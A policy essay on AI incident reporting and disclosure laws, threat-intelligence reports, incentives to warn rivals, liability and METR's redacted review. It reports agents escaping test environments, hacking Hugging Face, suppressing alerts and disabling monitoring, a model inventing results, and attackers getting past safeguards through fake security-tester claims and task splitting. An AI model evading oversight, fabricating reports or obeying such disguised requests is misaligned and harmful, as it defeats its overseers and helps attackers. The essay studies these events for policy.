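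California has faced pressure to widen its definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the Hugging Face break-in a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked officials for advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition.

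The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, include expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would still have to enact them.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) that SB 53 was meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. They want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. By that measure, the law has so far done badly on loss of control, because the state learned about the year's most important case even though the law did not require anyone to report it.

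Widening the definition would still leave some incidents out. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object to basing New York's law on the computing power used in training, because small models can now run capable agents. They cite University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The original developer of an open-weight model may never learn what happens on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang therefore want companies that deploy models to report incidents, as well as those that train them.

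### Where a report goes next

A report can help prevent similar accidents only if the lesson reaches other developers who could make the same mistake. None of the three laws guarantees this. After considering the risks to trade secrets and security, California's officials may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not list other developers as recipients.

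They may eventually learn something from an annual summary. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. An escape reported in January 2027 would normally appear in the January 2028 summary. Several generations of models could come out in the meantime, possibly with the same weakness.

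Anonymity is as hard to keep here as it is among the Forum's six members. An engineer would learn almost nothing from a line stating that two models had deceived their developers, and the law forbids including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

New York's first annual summary is due in 2028 and has similar limits. But DIGIT, the office that runs the law, can also write new rules, and the act allows it to consider requirements on "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". The wording is unclear, but DIGIT might be able to use it to make developers share what they learned from an incident, which would help other developers more than the annual summary.

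In the EU, the AI Office can compare reports from different companies and look for a common cause. GovAI recommends going further, with independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, after which the developer would plan how to fix what failed. Regulators would then check that the developer had made the changes and ensure that other developers learned the lessons. Investigators could write a technical account for other developers within weeks, leaving out the company's name and any details that would help an attacker. Some readers would guess the company anyway, but this risk seems acceptable if engineers get a warning they can use.

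Public registers don't fill the gap. The best known, the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on news reports, so it can show which kinds of publicly reported failure are becoming more common but can't include an escape that nobody has disclosed.

There don't seem to be any official figures for reports filed in 2026. California's first summary isn't due until January, and New York's reporting duty has not started. Newsom's announcement in November mentioned "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but that was not a count of filed reports. If California's first summary contains few or no incidents, the narrow definition of a reportable incident will be a more likely explanation than a lack of incidents.

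### Alerts between countries

Governments already have some power to pass reports to each other. The EU's AI Act lets officials exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. California can send reports to the federal government, and New York can send them to "other governmental entities", a phrase that doesn't exclude foreign ones. But governments don't have to use any of these powers.

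The international network of safety institutes was supposed to make such exchanges routine. It grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024, in which governments agreed to share information about models' capabilities and risks and, where appropriate, to monitor safety incidents. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

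In December 2025, the members of the international network of AI safety institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Most of its published work has been on joint testing. For example, institutes ran the same tests in different countries and languages and compared their results. Shared test methods make it easier for one institute to understand another's warning, but they don't require anyone to send one. China was not a founding member.

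After a summit with China in September 2026, the US announced a separate bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The channel could be most useful for preventing a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government. A quick message that it was an accident, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might keep them from retaliating. Chinese officials would have reason to be skeptical, since a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. US officials would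 also need to hear from the developer first, and existing US state laws might not require the company to report for days, or at all.

A channel for emergencies would do little to spread engineering lessons, because neither government is likely to describe a weakness in its best models to its main rival. They might share more about dangers that threaten both, such as a criminal group using AI to develop a biological weapon.

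The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to a general warning system because both governments and companies signed it. The signatories on November 9, 2026 were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

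The criticism in that headline is fair because the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so each signer has wide discretion over when an incident is serious enough to share. A company could keep its promise and still send an alert months after a dangerous escape. The call also lacks the signatures of two of the largest American developers, so an alert sent only to signatories would not reach them.

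The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a firmer model. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. If an accident could spread dangerous radiation across a border, the country where it happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith" and tell them the accident's nature, time and location. The convention sets no deadline in hours either, but it specifies what triggers a warning, who must receive it and what it must contain. Signatories to the Paris Call could add the same three elements before they settle the harder question of common risk limits. They could use the American guidance's definition of a control incident as the trigger, which doesn't require anyone to have been hurt.

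## Published reports on misuse by criminals and states

AI companies are more open about what criminals and foreign governments do with their models than about their own accidents. A threat-intelligence report is a published account of who misused a company's models, how they did it and how the company responded. Security firms wrote similar reports about hackers long before AI developers did. OpenAI began publishing its own in early 2024, and Anthropic and Google now publish them too. These reports can reach small developers and hospitals that have no part in the Frontier Model Forum's private exchanges, but attackers can also read them.

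### How a report is made

An investigation usually starts with a few suspicious accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's usage rules, intelligence partners and public information. The tools include classifiers that automatically scan a model's traffic for signs of abuse.

Investigators then look for other accounts that the same people control. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Anthropic found many of their accounts by following up recent public reporting, and more through private exchanges with other organizations. Once investigators are confident that a group of accounts belongs together, they treat it as one campaign and give it a code name.

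The next step is attribution, or working out who is behind the campaign. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained why the company blamed a 2025 espionage campaign on the Chinese state. He said the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of the Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had other evidence that he couldn't disclose. Outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust, because they can't check that evidence and office hours, which anyone can imitate, prove little by themselves.

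Attribution is also getting harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that skill no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because AI lets one person do what used to take a team. Some attackers also steal API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, so the developer's records point to the customer, who may not know about the theft. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys.

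The company bans the accounts, warns victims and the authorities when it thinks that is appropriate, and improves its filters. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Waiting to ban them all at once might have revealed more of the campaign, but it would have given the hackers longer inside their victims' networks. Anthropic published its report about two months after it detected the activity.

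### Extortion of at least 17 organizations

The main case in Anthropic's August 2025 report involves a criminal who stole data and demanded money to keep it private. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and claimed to be an authorized security tester.

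Claude looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into networks and sorted the stolen files. It also studied victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic says in one part of the report that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but mentions demands above $500,000 in another.

Anthropic did not explain how it first noticed the campaign. After banning the accounts, it began building a classifier for this kind of activity and sent technical details to "key partners". It gave everyone else a stage-by-stage description with simulated examples of the criminal's instructions and ransom notes. Another AI developer could use these to look for similar conversations on its own service, but a hospital had very little it could search for to check whether the same criminal had broken in.

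### Espionage against about 30 targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November. A group that Anthropic linked to China had targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's article opens by describing breaches of at least 30 organizations, which confuses targets with victims.

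The hackers had built software that split an intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. They also claimed to work for real security companies, which deceived the model until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided what to steal. The estimate covers the attacks but not the preparation. Klein told CyberScoop that building the software was the hardest part, and that people did it. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

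Other developers learned from the report how the hackers had disguised their requests. Security teams learned that the group relied mostly on common open-source tools, but the report contained no addresses or files to search for.

### An attack Google may have prevented

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several criminal groups were planning to attack many systems at once using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google's staff did not find the case by monitoring the company's own model. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began, so there is no count of victims.

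Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw, but it didn't believe the model was Gemini. It inferred a model's involvement from the criminals' code, which had the tidy layout and tutorial-style comments typical of a language model and included a severity score that the model had apparently invented. This is reasonable evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model discovered the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for help with the programming.

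Google can investigate cases like this because it owns Mandiant, a company that businesses hire after they are hacked. Google's reports combine Mandiant's work with records from Gemini and Google's own research. Anthropic mainly sees what attackers ask Claude to do, while Google can also see what they leave behind on victims' computers.

The tool's maker benefited most directly because it could fix the flaw. Other AI companies could use Google's list of the tools that attackers use to create accounts in bulk, hide their identities and combine access to several models.

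### What defenders need

Security teams look first for indicators of compromise, traces of an attack that they can search for in their own records. A typical indicator is the network address of an attacker's computer or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Toby Murray, a computer scientist, explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that if an organization finds the same traces, it can infer that the same campaign attacked it. He contrasts Anthropic's November report with a US government advisory on Chinese espionage that included such indicators.

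Indicators can go out of date quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a Russian espionage group with more than 20 targets had automated the replacement of its malware. AI agents checked each program against security products and rebuilt any that the products recognized. A published file fingerprint could become useless against such a group within days.

Descriptions of techniques tend to last longer, since attackers can change an address more easily than they can change how they work. Investigators often use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE, so that a security team can check its defenses against each method. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue does the same for AI systems. Google's May report sorts its findings by both catalogues.

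Defenders also need to know how widely they may share information, because some of it is useful only while attackers don't know that defenders have it. The color codes on ISAC warnings usually follow the Traffic Light Protocol. Recipients may not share red information with anyone else. They may share amber information with people who need it in their own organization and its clients, and green information within the wider security community. Information marked clear can go to anyone. A public report is effectively clear, so investigators have to leave out whatever needs a stricter label.

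### The missing indicators

The November 2025 report annoyed many security researchers. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it included no indicators and that existing tools could detect the techniques. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know more about where the model failed and how often people had to step in. A critique in the AI Incident Database had already noted that an earlier Anthropic report lacked indicators.

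mbgsec (2025), a security blog, added that Anthropic had withheld hard data from defenders while giving capable hackers a blueprint. This objection doesn't fit well with Beaumont's. If the techniques were as ordinary as he said, hackers had little to learn from them, although they might still have learned how to coordinate a model's work.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. "Within private circles, we are sharing," he told CyberScoop. Private sharing is a good reason not to publish anything that would reveal Anthropic's detection methods, but a less convincing reason not to publish attackers' addresses. Anthropic had already banned the accounts, so the hackers knew they had been discovered, and a possible victim without an agreement still had no indicators to check.

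Other AI developers need to recognize an attacker's accounts and requests, and a description of the false security-testing story helps them do that. Beaumont overlooked these developers, though he was right about what the report offered a company defending its network.

Anthropic's September 2026 report is much more detailed. It runs to 154 pages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, compared with 13 for the November report. Its sections on indicators of compromise for several groups cover the attackers' network addresses and the Telegram groups they used. An Associated Press story on WDBO's website says the report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. Critics had asked for some of these details ten months earlier.

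### Misuse that nobody reports

An accurate threat-intelligence report shows that a kind of misuse has happened but not how common it is, because the company reports only the most interesting of the cases it noticed. Anthropic acknowledges this selection, writing that its September cases "aren't typical misuse".

Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI for offensive tooling, such as writing malware. Google, by contrast, found that attackers most often use models for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary customers do. Different detection methods could explain much of this disagreement, because a request for malware is easier to recognize as misuse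 than a request for the names of a company's finance staff, which could come from a salesperson.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a company bans 400 accounts one year and 800 the next. Misuse may have doubled, or it may have stayed the same while the share the company caught rose from 20% to 40%.

An absence of cases can also be misleading. Anthropic reported in September that, apart from one distillation case, it had found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and pointed to their stronger safeguards. The safeguards may well have helped, but Fable had been publicly available for only about two months of the period covered, Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, and skilled attackers may have escaped notice.

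A single company often sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of a campaign. Google found a China-linked group using software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. As with distillation, the companies would have to compare records to see all of it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian influence campaign in Latin America. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create the campaign's content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Internal reports like these can reveal plans that public posts would not, but operators have an obvious reason to exaggerate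 their success to a superior.

The largest gap in these reports is misuse of open-weight models, which leaves no record with the developer. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that if she were a Chinese state hacker, she would have built something in-house instead of using Claude. She concluded that the group wanted to be seen, though it may just have thought Claude was better. In either case, the most secretive spies are probably the least likely to appear in a developer's report.

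Investigations of break-ins can partly fill this gap because they start with evidence from the victim. Google's zero-day case shows that investigators can sometimes recognize AI-written code without access to the model's records. But Google did not identify which model the criminals had used, so this method may not show whether an attack involved an open-weight model. The reports on closed models are still a useful warning. If open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months in hacking skill, as the UK AI Security Institute has found, attackers may soon be able to do similar things with open-weight models, where no company can monitor them.

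### Are the reports advertising?

Some critics regard these reports as marketing. A report of hackers doing serious damage with Claude also shows how capable Claude is. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the November 2025 report "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Another critic, a consultant quoted in The Stack, rated it "90% Flex 10% Value".

The companies do benefit from publishing these reports. Anthropic used its November report to argue that the abilities hackers exploited also make Claude crucial for defense. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) both announced new threat findings and promoted a Google security product. *Anthropic* (2025), by the technology advisory firm Constellation Research, observed that Anthropic's August report was winning the company "enterprise credibility".

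Companies also tend to describe the incidents they report as firsts. Anthropic called the espionage campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention. A year later, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated one (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Both claims could be true, since people approved important steps in the earlier campaign, but a reader who saw only the headlines would miss the difference.

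Commercial interests can influence which campaigns a company publicizes. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably from China, that spread the claim that AI data centers were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI depends on those data centers. OpenAI called the wider debate legitimate, and its findings about the accounts may be correct, but they don't show whether data centers raise bills or that Americans who say so are repeating foreign propaganda.

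Marketing does not fully explain these reports, though. Customers learn from these reports that criminals got past a company's safeguards, and Anthropic made its most prominent case less impressive by admitting that Claude had invented results. Some findings also have outside support. Anthropic's identification of the Russian espionage group is consistent with public reporting on the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. In July 2026, Microsoft had independently described how the group stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi.

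Readers have to trust the company on other claims. For example, only Anthropic has the records behind its estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. SC Media noted that major incident disclosures often come with technical indicators, outside validation and statements from government agencies. Developers could get outside validation without publishing their customers' data. OpenAI and Anthropic already let AISI and CAISI test unreleased models, and could let the same institutes inspect the records of a major case and confirm the main figures.

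## Competition, liability and confidentiality as reasons to withhold

A company that discloses a flaw in its own model bears most of the resulting harm, while rivals and the public get most of the benefit. Letting a safety institute check the company's published figures would make the company's reports more reliable, but it wouldn't give the company a reason to disclose such a flaw.

### A worked example

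The figures in this example are invented. Company A finds a flaw in its model and believes that a rival, company B, has the same one. If A warns B, the chance of a serious accident at B falls from 2% to 0.5%. An accident would cost B $10 billion. It would also cost A $1 billion, because customers and lawmakers would turn against the whole industry. Warning B would cost A $50 million in legal review, exposure to lawsuits and lost technical lead.

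The warning cuts the risk by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth $150 million to B and $15 million to A. Together they gain $165 million, or $115 million after the $50 million cost of the warning. But A pays that whole cost, so it would lose $35 million by warning B and therefore says nothing. This calculation may even overstate A's incentive to warn, because an accident at B could also bring A new customers.

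A would choose differently if warnings were cheaper. If the companies had already agreed on legal terms, for example, a warning might cost only $10 million, leaving A $5 million ahead. Warning several rivals at once might also help. If five rivals had the same flaw and A could warn them all for $50 million, its own benefit of about $75 million would exceed the cost. A shared channel like the Frontier Model Forum's offers this advantage, although each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

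A warning from B in return could also change A's decision. Suppose B finds a different flaw that also affects A, and a warning would save A $150 million. The table shows A's overall gain or loss in each case.

| | B warns A | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A warns B | +$115 million | −$35 million |
| A stays silent | +$150 million | $0 |

A gains $115 million if both developers share warnings rather than both staying silent. But whatever B does, A is $35 million better off saying nothing, so the exchange lasts only if B's warnings depend on A's. B can't see what A has found, so it can't tell whether a silent A has found nothing or is hiding something. A benefits from sharing only if doing so raises its chance of getting a warning back by more than about 23 percentage points (the $35 million it loses by sharing divided by the $150 million it gains from B's warning). If B would warn A 80%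 of the time after hearing from it and 60% of the time otherwise, the difference is only 20 points, so A would stay silent.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this kind of situation as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each believes it is in its own interest not to. The paper, written when all three worked at OpenAI, is about how much companies invest in safety, but its analysis also applies to warnings. It argues that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, when they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, and when they all lose a lot if no one does. Cooperation is also more likely if a company loses little by cooperating when others don't, and gains little by taking advantage of those that do.

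Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate more easily, because they can build trust and punish those that break it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this works less well when nobody can tell whether a company is keeping an agreement. Hidden flaws are an extreme case, since the other side may never learn that there was anything to share. A close race also increases what a company can gain from not cooperating.

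B could in principle pay A $60 million for the warning, which would still leave B $90 million better off and A $25 million better off. But B can't judge what a warning is worth before hearing it, and A would look like an extortionist if it demanded money to reveal a danger to the public. A contract made in advance that commits both companies to share seems more practical. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees binding commitments as an advantage of direct relationships between developers, and lists sharing information about incidents and near misses as a possible form of collaboration. Someone would still have to check that each company was sharing what it found.

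### A warning as evidence

Part of A's $50 million is legal risk. In a negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care. An email sent on March 3 to warn a rival about a flaw proves that the sender knew about the flaw by that date. If the same flaw causes an accident in the sender's own model in June, the victims' lawyers will ask what the company did in the meantime.

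The recipient has a similar problem, because once warned, it can no longer claim that it didn't know about the flaw. Its lawyers may prefer not to receive warnings that its engineers can't act on quickly. For the public, this is an argument for sending them, since a company with a warning on file has a stronger reason to fix the flaw.

Legal privilege offers limited protection. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A company can refuse to hand over its lawyer's memo about a flaw, but an engineer must still answer questions about the flaw under oath. If the company sends the memo to a rival, it will usually lose the privilege. Courts make an exception for parties with a common legal interest, but they disagree about how far the exception extends, and a shared wish for safer models may not qualify.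 Sending the memo to a government agency is also risky, because most federal appeals courts don't let a company show an agency a privileged document and then withhold it from people who sue the company.

Having lawyers commission an investigation does not always keep its findings from plaintiffs. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Capital One had also given the report to dozens of employees, several regulators and its accountant. An AI developer can reduce this risk by keeping its lawyers' analysis separate from a short technical warning, but plaintiffs may still obtain the warning.

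Shareholders may also have a legal claim if a company reassured them about a problem it knew to be serious and its share price fell when the truth came out. A private warning to a rival could help the shareholders prove what the company knew.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, accusing it of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and of being a public nuisance. He wants a court to change the company's practices and make it give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, Associated Press, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

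OpenAI's prior knowledge is central to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He alleges that the company broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He cites OpenAI's public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that it understood the danger. He also cites its admission to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

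OpenAI's safety research has also become part of the case. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a study it published a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

These allegations are untested. The complaint's opening argument draws heavily on what OpenAI published or told officials, and doesn't rely on any warning it sent to a rival. But the California Attorney General also describes material OpenAI handed over under subpoena, including redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about security incidents. A developer that describes an incident to outsiders therefore has to expect that state lawyers may eventually ask for the message.

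Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of refusing to give his office details of all the incidents it knew about, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the company should have said less. Its admissions are damaging partly because it had promised robust monitoring and secure test environments. If it had published the same research without those assurances, the state's claim of deception would be weaker.

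OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. If a court gives OpenAI little credit for these steps, other developers will have less reason to follow its example.

In June, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT users, alleging that they disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Even receiving a warning can therefore create evidence against a company.

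### How liability rewards fixing flaws

Liability also gives companies a reason to find and fix flaws. Askell and colleagues point out that a company gains less from rushing ahead of its rivals if it must pay for the resulting harm. In the worked example, part of B's $10 billion loss would be compensation to victims. If Congress abolished that liability, A might find it easier to send a warning, but B would have less reason to act on it.

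Ignorance isn't a reliable defense either. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes, partly because the board had no proper system for monitoring airplane safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. Florida's suit includes a strict liability count, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care and didn't know about the defect.

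Liability is a limited incentive. Askell and colleagues note that a catastrophe could cost more than a company can pay, and that some social harms are too diffuse to trace to a single company. Liability also gives a developer more reason to fix its own model than to warn a competitor, since US law generally doesn't require a company to warn of flaws in a competitor's product.

The best compromise is to keep companies liable for accidents but restrict the use of their warnings as evidence. US courts already apply a similar rule to repairs, so a plaintiff generally can't prove that a company was negligent by showing that it fixed something after an accident. A 2005 federal law also protects the reports of medical errors that hospitals send to patient safety organizations. The patient's lawyers can still get the original medical records, so a hospital can't hide a fact by putting it in a report.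 The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave some protection to companies that exchange warnings about cyberattacks.

An equivalent rule for AI could protect the message that one developer sends to another while leaving the sender's test records available to the courts. It should not protect a company that keeps using a dangerous model after sending the message. Otherwise, a company could warn its rivals mainly to improve its own legal position.

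### Trade secrets, privacy and dangerous findings

Some safety information would be difficult to share even without the risk of a lawsuit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information from the public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Each reason rules out a different audience. A company can give a working jailbreak to a rival's security team but shouldn't publish it, while it can show a training method to a government institute but will not want a rival to see it.

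Some findings are sensitive for both competitive and legal reasons. Suppose a developer discovers that a new training method makes its models better at programming but also teaches them to hide mistakes. Rivals need to know about the hidden mistakes before they use the method, but a useful warning would also reveal that it improves programming. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, so the developer could lose its rights by warning rivals informally. A confidentiality agreement can preserve those rights, but it cannot make a rival's engineers forget what they have learned.

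Evidence of misuse also raises privacy problems, because it often consists of customers' conversations. A series of questions about a virus may come from a terrorist or from a graduate student. If a developer passes the student's name to its competitors, the student could lose access to several models without knowing why. European data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data, and contracts with business customers may restrict sharing further. Developers can remove names and share patterns of behavior instead, but other developers then have more trouble finding the same person on their services.

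### METR's redacted review

Developers can avoid some of these problems by showing sensitive evidence to an independent evaluator and letting it publish its conclusions. Anthropic did this with METR, which investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". That access included forecasts, interviews with staff, test scores for internal models, and data on training and computing power.

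METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the report's main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it removed this material because it was confidential and could help rivals move faster.

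The agreement preserved some accountability by letting METR freely publish its highest-level conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check whether METR chose the right one. One of METR's central conclusions was that it had observed no bottleneck that might slow further progress, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of such bottlenecks.

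Two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show why outside access is still valuable. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not exactly false, but it gave readers the wrong impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

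The redactions then led to a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company refused on December 4. White, who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to Byrne that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

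In his reply the same day, also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". He also argued that a good reason not to publish the material doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it secret.

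Byrne is right about that distinction. Anthropic has a safety argument for secrecy as well as a commercial one, because faster progress at other companies could leave everyone less time to make models safe. But both arguments concern competitors, and a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models. The remaining risk is a leak. If Anthropic doesn't trust the committee to prevent one, it could let the UK AI Security Institute read the full report and tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz would accept the redactions in exchange for getting a report at all, but he has also endorsed a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

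### Confidential reporting in aviation

In aviation, too, safety warnings have stayed inside one company. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

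The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and could punish them, so NASA runs the system on the FAA's behalf. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database.

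People who report also benefit directly. The FAA can't use their reports to punish them unless a report concerns a crime or an accident. If the agency learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was unintentional and the pilot has no other recent violations on record. Pilots therefore have a reason to report even if nobody else does. In the worked example, a similar rule that saved A $40 million in expected penalties would make its warning worthwhile without any promise from B.

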